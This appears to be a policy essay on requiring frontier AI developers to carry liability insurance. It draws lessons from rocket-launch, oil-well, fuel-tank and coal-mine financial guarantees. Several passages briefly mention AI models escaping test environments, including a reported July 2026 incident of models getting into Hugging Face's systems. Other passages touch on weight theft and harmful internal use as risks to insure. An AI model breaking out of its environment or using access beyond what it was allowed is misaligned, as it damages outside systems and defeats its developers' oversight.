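Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to price individual AI systems, but argues that even a crude premium would restrain expansion if it were based on a developer's size, the scale of its deployment and the industries it serves. Trout believes the race for market share leads companies to release AI too quickly and too widely. The insurer could separately require precautions by refusing to cover a developer that did not meet a safety standard.

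The cyber record supports part of this argument, since revenue and industry have been good enough proxies for risk to keep total premiums in line with total claims in most years. But Trout offers no evidence that cyber premiums led companies to put less of their business online, which is what restraint would mean in that market. For AI, the strength of the restraint depends on how much of the premium varies with the risk.

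### What a $2 billion policy would cost

Suppose a developer must buy $2 billion of cover, the amount Trout suggests, and has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing a loss that uses up the whole limit. Ignoring smaller losses, the insurer's expected loss is 0.5 per cent of $2 billion, or $10 million a year.

The insurer also needs the money to pay. If it ties up the full $2 billion, and its investors want 8 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $160 million. Ignoring expenses, the premium is $170 million, or 8.5 per cent of the limit. In general,

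premium = *pL* + *rK*,

where *p* is the chance of a total loss, *L* is the limit, *K* is the capital set aside and *r* is the return that investors want on it.

| Chance of a total loss each year | Expected loss | Cost of capital | Premium | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | $1 million | $160 million | $161 million | 8.05 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | $10 million | $160 million | $170 million | 8.5 per cent |
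| 5 per cent | $100 million | $160 million | $260 million | 13 per cent |

A tenfold increase in the probability, from 0.5 to 5 per cent, raises the premium by only about half, because the price depends more on the scarcity of capital than on the forecast. Two insurers whose estimates of the probability differed by a factor of 100 could still quote premiums of 8 and 13 per cent. The lack of data is therefore less of an obstacle to quoting a price than it first appears.

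The result is close to what insurers told Trout, which was that a few of them might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. For $2 billion, raising the capital at all would be harder than setting the price. American insurers collected $7.5 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026), so a total loss under this policy would exceed a quarter of that year's premiums.

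The calculation assumes that the insurer sets aside the full limit for this one client. An insurer that can use the same money to back unrelated risks needs less. If $500 million were enough, the capital would cost $40 million and the premium would be 2.5 per cent of the limit. The nuclear pool charges far less, about 0.22 per cent for a site with one reactor. By the earlier rough estimate, its 56 sites would pay a total of $84 million a year. Before any claims or expenses, that would give investors an 8 per cent return on about $1 billion of capital, enough to cover two total losses. With only five AI developers to insure, a pool could not hold so little capital per client.

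Cheaper capital also makes the premium more sensitive to the estimated probability of a loss. With $500 million set aside, raising that probability from 0.5 to 5 per cent raises the premium from 2.5 to 7 per cent of the limit, nearly three times as much. A large pool would therefore make AI cover more affordable, but its underwriters would need a better estimate of the probability.

### A premium that works like an entry fee

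A large capital charge weakens Trout's argument about restraint. If a developer took on twice as much risky work and its chance of a total loss rose from 0.5 to 1 per cent, its premium would rise from $170 million to $180 million, about 6 per cent. If it halved its risk instead, it would save $5 million. That saving equals the expected loss the developer prevents, so it is the correct reward for reducing harm within the policy limit, but it is small compared with the $165 million the developer would still pay.

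A premium of this kind works mainly as an entry fee. It could keep a small company out of the market without slowing Anthropic much. A $170 million premium would be about 0.13 per cent of the $131 billion Anthropic reported having on hand in its October 2026 prospectus.

The law could strengthen the restraint by tying the required limit to the developer's activity, which Trout mentions as a way to make cover affordable for smaller companies. A developer that doubled its training or deployment would then need twice the cover, $4 billion, and its capital charge would also double. Its premium would rise by at least $170 million rather than $10 million. This would restrain expansion even without an accurate forecast, but only while insurers could find the extra capital.

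### Paying extra for not knowing the odds

Underwriters often charge more when they do not trust their estimate of the probability of a loss. Economists call this extra charge an ambiguity loading. It helps protect the insurer against underpricing all its policies at once. For example, an insurer that thinks the chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0.05 or 5 per cent could charge for the average, about 2.5 per cent, but if the higher figure is right, it is probably right for every developer the insurer covers.

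An insurer might cover five developers for $2 billion each and want enough capital to survive all but one year in 2,000. If it knew that each developer had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of a total loss each year, three or more losses would occur in only about one year in 6,500, so $4 billion, enough for two losses, would be sufficient. If the true chance is instead either 0.05 or 5 per cent for all five, and the insurer considers both equally likely, the probability of three or more losses in a year is about 1 in 1,700, and it needs $6 billion. At an 8 per cent cost of capital, the extra $2 billion costs $160 million a year, which adds $32 million to each developer's premium, or 1.6 per cent of the limit. The average risk is the same in both cases, so the extra charge is due entirely to the insurer's uncertainty about the true chance of loss.

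These loadings complicate one of Trout's best examples of successful pricing. A 1981 study worked backwards from nuclear premiums and found that insurers seemed to expect serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000, and later accident data showed that the insurers' figure was closer. But a premium includes much more than the expected loss. Read as a forecast, the 8.5 per cent premium above would imply that the insurer expected a total loss every 12 years, when it had assumed one every 200. The nuclear insurers may have looked accurate partly because they charged heavily for uncertainty.

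### Losses with no stable average

The size of a loss can be even harder to estimate than its probability. The Geneva Association lists very large maximum losses and large average losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. Average losses can change quickly even where insurers have plenty of claims data. At the insurer Chubb, the average cyber claim from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in 2025 to $4.4 million, almost seven times the 2021 figure, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Chubb attributed the increase partly to the rising cost of lawsuits and business interruption.

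For some risks a stable average may not exist at all. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of at least $100 million, and that a loss of at least twice any given size is always half as likely. For a policy with a limit *L* of $100 million or more, the insurer's expected yearly payout is then

$1 million × (1 + ln(*L* / $100 million)).

The expected cost of cover is about $4 million a year with a $2 billion limit and $8.6 million with a $200 billion limit. Every doubling of the limit adds another $700,000, so the expected cost of unlimited cover is infinite. Real losses cannot exceed the value of everything that could be destroyed, but the expected cost then depends on the maximum loss the modeller assumes.

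An insurer that limits its cover to $2 billion does not need to know whether the worst case is $200 billion or $20 trillion. It can set a defensible premium for the layer it insures even if nobody can do so for the whole risk. But the premium does not reflect harm above the limit, so a developer that responded only to its premium would ignore the largest disasters.

### Building a model where there are no claims

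Some people have tried to use other records in place of the missing claims data. Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring whether to start an AI insurance company, planned to cover AI tools that do legal work. If reviewers could not distinguish a tool's error rate from a human lawyer's, they would assume that the tool was equally likely to cause a malpractice claim and use lawyers' claims history to set the premium. They gave up the venture after failing to find a reinsurer to back it, though they still thought the idea promising.

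Their method suits ordinary professional mistakes, but no profession has a claims history for releasing a system that attacks a power grid. Flo and Rudolf also thought frontier developers would make poor customers, because those companies know much more about the risk than an insurer does.

Trout is more hopeful about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Insurers can do this cheaply with a live AI model, whereas nobody can stage repeated accidents at a nuclear plant. The results are most useful for failures that happen fairly often. If 1,000 independent attempts to misuse a model all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, criminals who automated 10,000 similar attempts might succeed 30 times.

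A catastrophe model must also estimate what happens after the AI fails. It might multiply the number of people who would attempt an attack by the chance that the AI gives them the help they need, the chance that defences fail and the damage that follows. If each of these four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Insurers are still at an early stage of this work. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association was asking for views on how large the losses might be in scenarios such as an AI malfunction that shuts down a company's systems. CyberCube, which models cyber catastrophes, argues that insurers must establish what is new about AI risk before they can underwrite it soundly.

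An error of that size would distort a public charge, such as Trout's fee on training runs, far more than a private premium. If the true chance of a total loss were 4 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent, the fair price of the fully backed $2 billion policy would be 12 per cent of the limit instead of 8. Trout's fee has no charge for capital and rises in direct proportion to the estimate, so a fee that should have been $81 million would be $1 million.

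## Rocket launches: setting the required amount before each launch

Any mandate has to state how much cover is enough. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the amount before each commercial rocket launch. Launch licensing is therefore the closest precedent for requiring cover before a frontier training run, as Weil suggested in 2024. Congress created the system in 1988, partly because of the government's treaty obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). One treaty requires a country to pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground.

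The FAA bases the required amount on the "maximum probable loss". The current rules, in eCFR's *Part 440—Financial Responsibility*, define this as the largest loss from injury or property damage reasonably expected from the launch. For third parties, a loss counts as reasonably expected if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance. For government property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. The FAA has 90 days to set the figure once it has the necessary information. The company must normally prove it is insured at least 30 days before launch activities begin, though it can offer another financial guarantee instead, such as money in escrow.

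### From falling debris to a dollar figure

The FAA's method starts with a computer simulation of thousands of accidents, according to its 2017 report to Congress, *Development of an Updated Maximum Probable Loss Method*. The simulation covers each moment the rocket could fail and each way it could then behave. It tracks every fragment to the ground and counts the people the fragments would kill or seriously injure, with separate models for people outdoors and inside buildings. Combining these counts with the estimated probability of each accident gives the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.

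The FAA finds the number of casualties at which that chance falls to 1 in 10 million and values each casualty at $3 million. It estimates property damage in a similar way. Casualties determine about 80 per cent of the third-party requirements for flights, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an advisory committee made up mostly of space companies.

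An invented launch shows how this works, leaving property aside.

| Casualties | Chance of at least this many | Loss at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $3 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | $30 million |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | $90 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | $300 million |

The company must carry $90 million of cover. An accident with 100 casualties is possible, but it is too unlikely to affect the requirement.

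The threshold is a policy choice. In 1996 the FAA explained that at 1 in 1 million the maximum probable loss would be zero and companies would need no third-party insurance. It did not believe Congress had intended this, so it chose a threshold low enough to require insurance. The FAA's committee now recommends 1 in 1 million, arguing that with newer methods companies would still need insurance at that level. In the example, this would cut the required cover from $90 million to $30 million without making the launch any safer. The value assigned to a casualty is also open to dispute. The FAA has used $3 million since 1988, although a study it commissioned in 2015 suggested roughly doubling the figure.

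The record of past launches cannot confirm odds as small as these. The committee counts about 1,000 American launches since 1986 without an injury to an uninvolved member of the public. That record alone is consistent with an injury in as many as 0.3 per cent of launches, 30,000 times the threshold. The calculation is defensible because engineers can separately study how often rockets fail, how debris falls and where people live. Regulators can therefore set a required amount without a history of claims if they have good evidence about each part. That amount is only the policy's limit, so insurers still have to work out the premium.

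Even for rockets, outsiders struggle to check the danger. The news organisation ProPublica reported that nearly a year after a SpaceX Starship rocket exploded, it was still unclear how close the wreckage had come to aircraft. The FAA also refused to give its own advisory committee full access to the reports behind its calculations.

### The ceiling and the government's promise above it

The law limits the required cover to $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property. If insurers worldwide offer less than that at a reasonable cost, the requirement falls to the amount they offer. As with nuclear power, a shortage of insurance reduces the required amount instead of stopping the activity. According to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, the FAA has pointed to NASA's practice of comparing the cost of insurance with the cost of the launch. By that test, a $170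 million premium might be reasonable for a $5 billion training run but not for a $200 million one, so the richest developers would face the strictest requirement.

Above the required insurance, the government can pay up to another $1.5 billion per launch, adjusted for inflation since 1989. That came to about $3 billion in 2016. The company is responsible for anything beyond that amount. The government pays only if Congress provides the money, and it does not cover the company's wilful misconduct. This arrangement applies to licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, a copy of the statute. Congress has changed that deadline nine times since 1999.

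The government may also pay claims that a policy's standard exclusions rule out. This matters for rockets carrying nuclear material, which insurers will not cover. The committee thinks these launches cannot meet the ordinary insurance requirement and wants the government to pay nuclear claims from the first dollar. An AI mandate could face the same problem with war or the failure of critical infrastructure.

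### A Falcon 9 flight

FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for SpaceX's Falcon rockets gives the amounts for one of the company's routine flights. In April 2024, a flight carrying a group of Starlink satellites from Kennedy Space Center needed $53 million of third-party cover if the booster, the rocket's reusable first stage, did not return to land, and $160 million if it did, presumably because the returning booster put more people and buildings at risk. At $3 million per casualty, the $107 million difference is equivalent to about 36 more deaths or serious injuries. If the booster returned to land, the flight also needed $100 million of cover for government property. Preparations on the ground had their own requirements.

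Third-party insurance requirements are often around $100 million, but those for large rockets can reach the legal maximum of $500 million. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) required that amount for Starship's third flight, and the FAA required it again for the ninth, according to Zafar's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*. The FAA may have calculated a higher figure, but the law would not have let it require more. Actual claims have been much smaller. One Starship explosion broke windows and damaged cars in a nearby town, according to the law firm Taft's *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*.

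Insurers can supply these sums, but their capacity is limited. The committee thought requirements of $300 million to $400 million across the whole industry would probably be unachievable, and that one catastrophic claim could make insurers raise prices sharply or withdraw cover. The $2 billion that Trout suggests for a leading AI developer is four times the legal maximum for a rocket launch.

### What would count as the launch of an AI model?

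A flight has a clear beginning and end. Under the Falcon licence, it starts when the first stage ignites and ends when SpaceX last controls the vehicle. A training run also has a start date, but the danger comes mainly from what the resulting model can do, or what people can do with it. Before releasing anything, a developer may test a model halfway through training, train it further, use it inside the company and build a successor from it.

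Serious harm could happen during that time. A thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without the developer's safeguards. A model could break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they got into Hugging Face's systems. Or a model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer could damage outside systems it has permission to use.

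To cover these harms, a law could require developers to have insurance before any training run above a set amount of computing power. The law would also have to say when the insurance could end. Insurance for an orbital launch normally lasts until about 30 days after ignition or the release of the payload. That would be too short for an AI model, because a thief could use a stolen copy years later.

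A longer period makes the insurance more expensive. If investors want 8 per cent a year, setting aside $500 million for 30 days costs about $3.3 million, and the insurer can then use the same money for another launch. Setting aside $500 million for three years costs $120 million. A training run would therefore cost far more to insure than a launch, even if both were equally likely to cause a loss.

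### Trying the same calculation for a training run

A regulator that followed the FAA's method would need a counterpart for each step.

| Step | Evidence for a rocket | Evidence for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | Past flights and tests of components | No agreed estimate for theft, escape or harmful internal use |
| What happens next | Physics of explosions and falling debris | Capability and safety tests, which reveal only part of what a model might do |
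| Who is exposed | Maps of people and buildings | No agreed estimate, since the victims could be anywhere online |
| Size of the loss | $3 million per casualty, plus repair costs | A similar value per casualty, but no agreed estimate for wider economic damage |

The regulator would also have to do much of this before the model existed. Engineers can examine a rocket before it launches, but developers can't test a model's abilities until they have done at least some of the training. The launch rules offer a partial solution, because the FAA can change the required amount when it gets new information. An AI regulator could set a provisional amount and revise it after tests at fixed points during training.

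Suppose its experts agree on three possible disasters from a run. An escape during testing has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 million of damage. Harmful internal use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion. Theft followed by an attack on a power grid has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 billion. At the launch threshold of 1 in 10 million, the maximum probable loss is $100 billion.

If other experts put the chance of the power-grid attack at 1 in 100 million, the attack drops out of the calculation and the maximum probable loss falls to $2 billion. Experts could plausibly disagree by a factor of a thousand, since the earlier catastrophe model allowed an even wider range.

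A ceiling like the one for rockets would hide this disagreement. With a limit of $500 million, the developer would need the same cover whether the calculation gave $2 billion or $100 billion. The regulator would only need to show that the loss could exceed $500 million, which is much easier. But the required amount would no longer distinguish a dangerous run from an extremely dangerous one, and at least three-quarters of the estimated loss would be uninsured.

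### Computing power as a shortcut

A regulator could skip the loss calculation and base the required amount on the computing power used in training. Launch regulation gives some support for starting with a rough formula. From the early 1990s until 2015, the FAA estimated casualties by multiplying the area where debris could injure people by the local population density. It then adjusted for fires and collapsed buildings, and assumed property damage would cost half as much as the casualties. The FAA found this method simple and cautious, but it worked poorly for small rockets launched from remote areas.

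That formula included the people in danger, whereas computing power, like a rocket's thrust, measures only size. The same Falcon 9 needed three times as much cover when its booster returned to land, which could not be predicted from thrust alone. Similarly, two training runs of equal size could produce models with very different access to the internet and protection against theft. Developers could also stay below a threshold by splitting up a run or finding a more efficient training method, so the law would have to count related runs together and revise the threshold regularly.

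Computing power would work better as the trigger for a review. Developers have to plan it before a large training run, and a regulator can check it against their chips and electricity use. The required amount could then depend on the developer's security, the model's test results and the access the model will have. A regulator without reliable estimates of loss could use a few fixed amounts, such as $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, and state that they are policy choices.

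### A policy for each run or for each year

The main advantage of requiring insurance for each run is that a developer must stop if it is not insured. The disadvantages are delay and cost. If a regulator took the FAA's full 90 days to set the amount and the developer then had to file proof of insurance 30 days before starting, a run could wait four months. A developer with four large runs in a year would also need four policies. If each had a $2 billion limit held for the whole year, the capital behind them would cost $640 million at 8 per cent, compared with $160 million for one yearly policy covering all four runs. The cheaper policy would provide less protection, because one disaster could use up the limit shared by all four.

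A yearly policy, which Weil prefers, would also cover older models and internal work that did not involve a new training run. A law could still make developers wait before each new frontier training run until the insurer had reassessed the risk and given written approval.

Launch regulation already combines the two approaches. SpaceX's Falcon licence covers many flights and lists the required amount for each type of mission, so a routine flight does not need a new licence. The FAA revised that list 20 times between February 2019 and April 2024, often to add a new kind of mission. An AI regulator could likewise publish amounts for different activities and raise the amount required of a developer when the developer started a larger training run or gave a model wider access.

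A policy would give victims little security if the insurer could cancel it halfway through a training run. Under the launch rules, cover stays in force even if the company fails to pay its premium, and nobody can reduce it early without the FAA's approval. An AI insurer bound by the same rule could not withdraw after a worrying test result, so it would need another way to respond, such as a contractual right to make the developer pause the run or pay a higher premium.

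## Oil wells, fuel tanks and coal mines: guarantees against bankruptcy

Every commercial reactor in the United States must carry insurance, so nobody can compare insured plants with uninsured ones. Oil and gas producers in Texas offer a better test. In 2001 the state ordered all of them to post a financial guarantee, with deadlines in different months. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used those deadlines to measure the rule's effect. It found that small producers did much less environmental damage under the rule, and that most of the output they gave up moved to larger firms with better records.

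Many Texas producers were judgment-proof. About 5,300 firms produced oil or gas throughout 2001, most with yearly revenue below $1 million, according to Boomhower's dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015). A bad blowout, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, can cost tens of millions of dollars. Producers could also close down without plugging their old wells with cement. These "orphan wells" can pollute groundwater, and the state has to pay to plug them. Fines were a weak deterrent. Texas collected only about a third of the penalties it imposed for oil and gas violations in 2001 and 2002, mostly because the companies had gone out of business with no assets.

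### A bond of $2 a foot

The rule required $2 of cover for each foot of well depth, or $6,600 for a well of average depth. A producer could instead cover all its wells with one "blanket" bond of $25,000, $50,000 or $250,000, depending on how many it had. About 97 per cent of bonded producers bought a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state if the producer goes out of business and leaves pollution behind. A typical producer paid 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond's value each year. A risky one could pay more than 10 to 15 per cent and might have to provide collateral. A $25,000 bond could therefore cost a typical producer about $500 a year and a risky one $3,750.

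Each producer had to comply when it renewed its yearly operating licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the company had first registered, not on its wealth or safety, so Boomhower could compare companies that renewed just before the rule took effect with those that renewed just after. The exit rates below come from the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, and each year runs from March to February.

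| Size of producer | Approximate yearly revenue | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | Under $27,000 | 16.5 per cent | 28.3 per cent | 8.4 per cent |
| Second fifth | $27,000 to $86,000 | 9.9 per cent | 22.1 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| Middle fifth | $86,000 to $251,000 | 8.2 per cent | 13.5 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000 to $1 million | 6.4 per cent | 9.2 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
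| Largest fifth | Over $1 million | 7.0 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 4.3 per cent |

After adjusting for oil prices and the time of year, Boomhower estimated that the rule raised the exit rate by about five to seven percentage points, or roughly 270 to 370 companies. An opinion piece in a Texas newspaper had warned that the rule could ruin thousands.

The companies that left tended to be more dangerous. According to the dissertation, they had broken water protection rules 42 per cent more often per well than those that stayed. For 22 per cent of them, plugging all their wells would have cost more than two years' revenue, compared with 9.5 per cent of the others. Other operators took over about 88 per cent of their leases, so their oil was still extracted. The smaller producers that stayed cut their output by about 5 per cent.

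This is good evidence that a mandate can remove companies that were viable only because they could leave others to pay for their damage. The same result would be more worrying in AI. Texas producers sell into a world oil market, so losing a few hundred of them did not reduce competition much. But if a mandate drove out the smaller AI developers, the richest few would have even more of the market.

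### Fewer abandoned wells and blowouts

Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. The number of orphan wells per lease held by these companies fell by 65 per cent overall and by 76 per cent among the smallest four-fifths of firms. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25 per cent but hardly changed among large drillers, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study.

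Boomhower compared several years before the rule with several years after it, because these events are too rare to compare month by month. The environmental results are therefore less certain than the exit figures, since something else could have changed in the meantime. Boomhower checked the other Texas oil and gas rules of 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, a neighbouring state with a similar industry. Well blowouts in Texas fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, and by 51 per cent after allowing for the trend in Louisiana.

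The bonds probably do not explain that whole fall. In the 1990s the smallest firms, which together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas, had about 40 per cent of its blowouts, so preventing all of theirs would have cut the total by only that much. Either larger producers also became safer, although the rule had little other visible effect on them, or the blowout rate fell for another reason. The evidence on orphan wells is stronger because the improvement came from the small firms that the rule was meant to change.

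The results for the largest fifth of companies do not show that mandates have no effect on rich companies. This group starts at about $1 million of revenue, far too little to pay for a bad blowout, so many of its members were judgment-proof too. Their bonds were also small. A company with 1,000 wells could cover them all for $250,000, or $250 a well. The study therefore provides no evidence of how large companies would respond to a guarantee that was large for them. A $2 billion AI policy might be similarly small for Anthropic, since it equals about 1.5 per cent of the $131 billion the company had on hand.

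### Why such small bonds worked

The bonds were far smaller than the possible damage. Boomhower very roughly estimated the harm from one orphan well at $120,000, mostly because of the risk to groundwater. That is about 18 times the $6,600 bond on an average well. But plugging a well cost only about $5,600 on one estimate, so the bond was large enough to pay for that precaution, though not for the harm.

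AI developers may have some duties of this kind. If a developer went bankrupt, for instance, somebody would have to guard or delete its models so that thieves could not copy them. A regulator could estimate the cost of that work and require a bond to pay for it, without estimating the damage a stolen model might do. Such a bond would be a useful addition to an insurance mandate, but it would not compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

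A small guarantee can do little for victims, as a 2013 railway accident showed. A train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people and causing an estimated $200 million of damage. The railway had $25 million of liability insurance and declared bankruptcy.

Even a bond set to match the cost of a precaution can become too small. Texas still requires $2 a foot from companies that bond their wells one by one, but the state's regulator put the average cost of plugging at about $16 a foot in 2024, according to Oil & Gas Watch. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the cost of plugging and cleaning up the state's orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026. An AI mandate with a fixed amount would need regular increases to avoid becoming inadequate in the same way.

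### Selling the well before the bill arrives

A company can also escape clean-up costs by selling the asset to a buyer who will never pay them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent changed hands in a typical year. Wells that earned little were the most likely to be sold, often to a smaller company, according to the summary in NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had not been sold.

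Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small company with low costs can keep an old well running longer. Others let a rich company hand its obligations to a poor one. In an interview with Resources for the Future, Armitage recommended requiring an adequate guarantee from the start of a well's life, while the first owner can still afford it.

A frontier developer could do something similar by selling an older model, or the right to run it, to a company with few assets. The law could prevent this by requiring the buyer to prove it has the same cover before the transfer. If cover began with the training run, money would also be available before the model had any buyers.

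### Flat fees and risk-based premiums for fuel tanks

Petrol stations provide evidence on how to price these guarantees. Their underground tanks can rust and leak fuel into drinking water, and in the late 1980s US federal rules began to require tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, and station owners protested that many would have to close. In response, many states set up public funds that met the requirement.

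The funds typically charged about $100 a year for each tank and raised most of their money from a tax on fuel. An owner with a rusting 30-year-old tank paid the same as one with a new double-walled tank. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

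*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares fuel-tank leaks over 14 years in Michigan with those in Illinois and Indiana, which kept their public funds. After Michigan switched from its public fund to private insurance, the share of its tank sites with leaks fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the other two states. That amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided in eight years, a saving of about $400 million at an average clean-up cost of $125,000.

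Private insurers gave owners a reason to replace or close bad tanks before they leaked. One large insurer, Zurich, charged base premiums from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, according to Yin, Kunreuther and White's 2009 version of *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*. Zurich gave a 10 per cent discount for each of several extra precautions, such as advanced leak detection, and charged 10 to 20 per cent more after a leak. Replacing three old tanks could save a station about $5,000 a year in premiums, but would have saved it nothing under a flat fee.

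The comparison is unusually reliable because all Michigan's owners lost the public fund at once, so careful owners could not be the only ones to switch to private insurance. Comparing the states also helps separate the effect of this change from that of stricter technical rules, which were closing old sites everywhere. Between 1990 and 2003, the number of active sites fell by 61 per cent in both Michigan and Illinois.

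Yin and colleagues think the result is unlikely to be due to privately insured owners hiding leaks to avoid higher premiums, because inspectors visited every two or three years, buyers normally tested a site before purchase, and an owner who concealed a leak could face a penalty of $11,000 a day. The data on tank age are a bigger weakness. Installation dates were missing for 14 per cent of Michigan's tanks but for more than half of those in the other two states, so the researchers had to estimate which of those tanks were in use each year.

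### Would a discount change an AI developer's behaviour?

The Michigan result is a strong reason for any public fee on AI training to depend on verifiable precautions, such as security against theft, as well as computing power.

Private insurers would struggle to offer AI developers discounts as powerful as those for tank owners. Tank leaks are small and mostly independent, so an insurer needs little capital for each tank and most of the premium can vary with the risk. Zurich's highest base premium for tanks was ten times its lowest. For the $2 billion AI policy priced earlier, where the insurer sets aside the full limit, a tenfold increase in risk raises the premium by only about 50%. An AI insurer would probably influence developers more by refusing to cover those that lacked a particular precaution than by offering discounts.

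Tank insurers also had thousands of leaks to learn from, and inspectors could see or look up the main causes, such as a tank's age, material and walls. Few of a frontier model's dangers are as easy to inspect.

Compulsory insurance for tanks also left the state with less to check. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that insurance reduced toxic releases from tanks, and argued that a regulator can more easily confirm that a company has a policy than that it follows safe practices. This advantage matters much less for five frontier developers, which a regulator could inspect directly, than for tens of thousands of petrol stations.

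Nobody could measure a mandate's effect on AI catastrophes the same way. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, and a mandate halves that chance. The probability of ten years without a disaster would rise from about 61 to 78 per cent. That is a large benefit, but ten years without a disaster would be the most likely outcome even without the mandate, so they would not show that it had worked. Researchers would have to count smaller events instead, such as stolen models or escapes from tests. In the tank study, researchers could rely on the counts because the law punished owners who hid leaks, and AI developers would need a similar duty to report.

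### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

American coal companies have to restore the land they mine and guarantee that they can pay for the work. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) explains that federal law lets some of them self-bond, which means giving this guarantee on the strength of their own finances, without buying a bond or providing collateral. An earlier GAO review of the rules for coal, other minerals, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power found that only surface coal mining allowed self-bonding.

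Between August 2015 and April 2016, the country's three largest coal companies, Peabody Energy, Alpha Natural Resources and Arch Coal, filed for bankruptcy. They had pledged $2.3 billion in self-bonds, according to the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *GAO Says Get Rid of Self Bonding*. Wyoming Public Media (2018) reported that the clean-up bill "nearly fell on taxpayer shoulders".

By 2017, self-bonds had shrunk to about 12 per cent of the $10.2 billion of coal guarantees held nationwide, according to *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'* (Climate Home News). That is about $1.2 billion, roughly half of what the three bankrupt companies alone had pledged, so companies or regulators had replaced or released at least $1.1 billion of self-bonds. Wyoming still held $426 million of them. GAO asked Congress to consider ending self-bonding, and the Interior Department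 neither agreed nor disagreed.

Self-bonding failed because the guarantee depended on the same coal business that created the clean-up obligation. When demand for coal fell, the companies earned less and their mines became more likely to close, and clean-up falls due when a mine closes. All the large companies weakened together, so regulators could not rely on one to take over another's mines. A regulator could have demanded a proper bond once a company's finances began to deteriorate, but the company would have had to pay for it when it could least afford to.

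These bankruptcies are evidence about whether money is available for clean-up, but not about how carefully companies behave. It is also easier to guarantee payment for coal clean-up than for an AI disaster, because the company knows it will have to restore the land and engineers can estimate the cost from the area disturbed.

The case against letting companies guarantee their own liabilities is stronger for AI than for coal. Damage to the land does not usually cause a coal company's bankruptcy, but an AI disaster could bankrupt the developer responsible. Anthropic would pass almost any financial test today, but the test would measure its wealth before the disaster that the guarantee is meant to cover. A slump in the AI industry could also weaken every developer's guarantee at once, as the fall in coal demand did to coal companies' guarantees.

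Outside guarantors are safer only if their finances do not depend on the same industry. The energy research group IEEFA reports that surety companies backed 76 per cent of coal guarantees, and that GAO questioned whether they could pay. An insurer with large investments in AI companies would be a poor guarantor for an AI developer, because a disaster could reduce the value of those investments just as the claims arrived.

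Self-insurance saves a rich company money, but GAO found that coal companies had no more difficulty getting other kinds of guarantee, according to Wyoming Public Media. A developer rich enough to promise $2 billion safely can afford to put $2 billion of government bonds in a trust that its other creditors cannot touch. The trust would secure the money for victims but, like the captive insurers Trout would bar, it would not bring in an outside inspector.

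## Weil's proposal: insure the harms that can be paid for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would make an outside insurer the main inspector of each frontier developer. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their models cause and would have to insure as much of it as private capital can pay for. Courts could not collect damages beyond that amount after a disaster, so Weil proposed in 2024 that they award extra damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. He has since shifted his emphasis, arguing in a July 2026 essay that insurers would make good inspectors even if nobody solves the problem of the largest disasters.

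### Strict liability and one policy for the whole company

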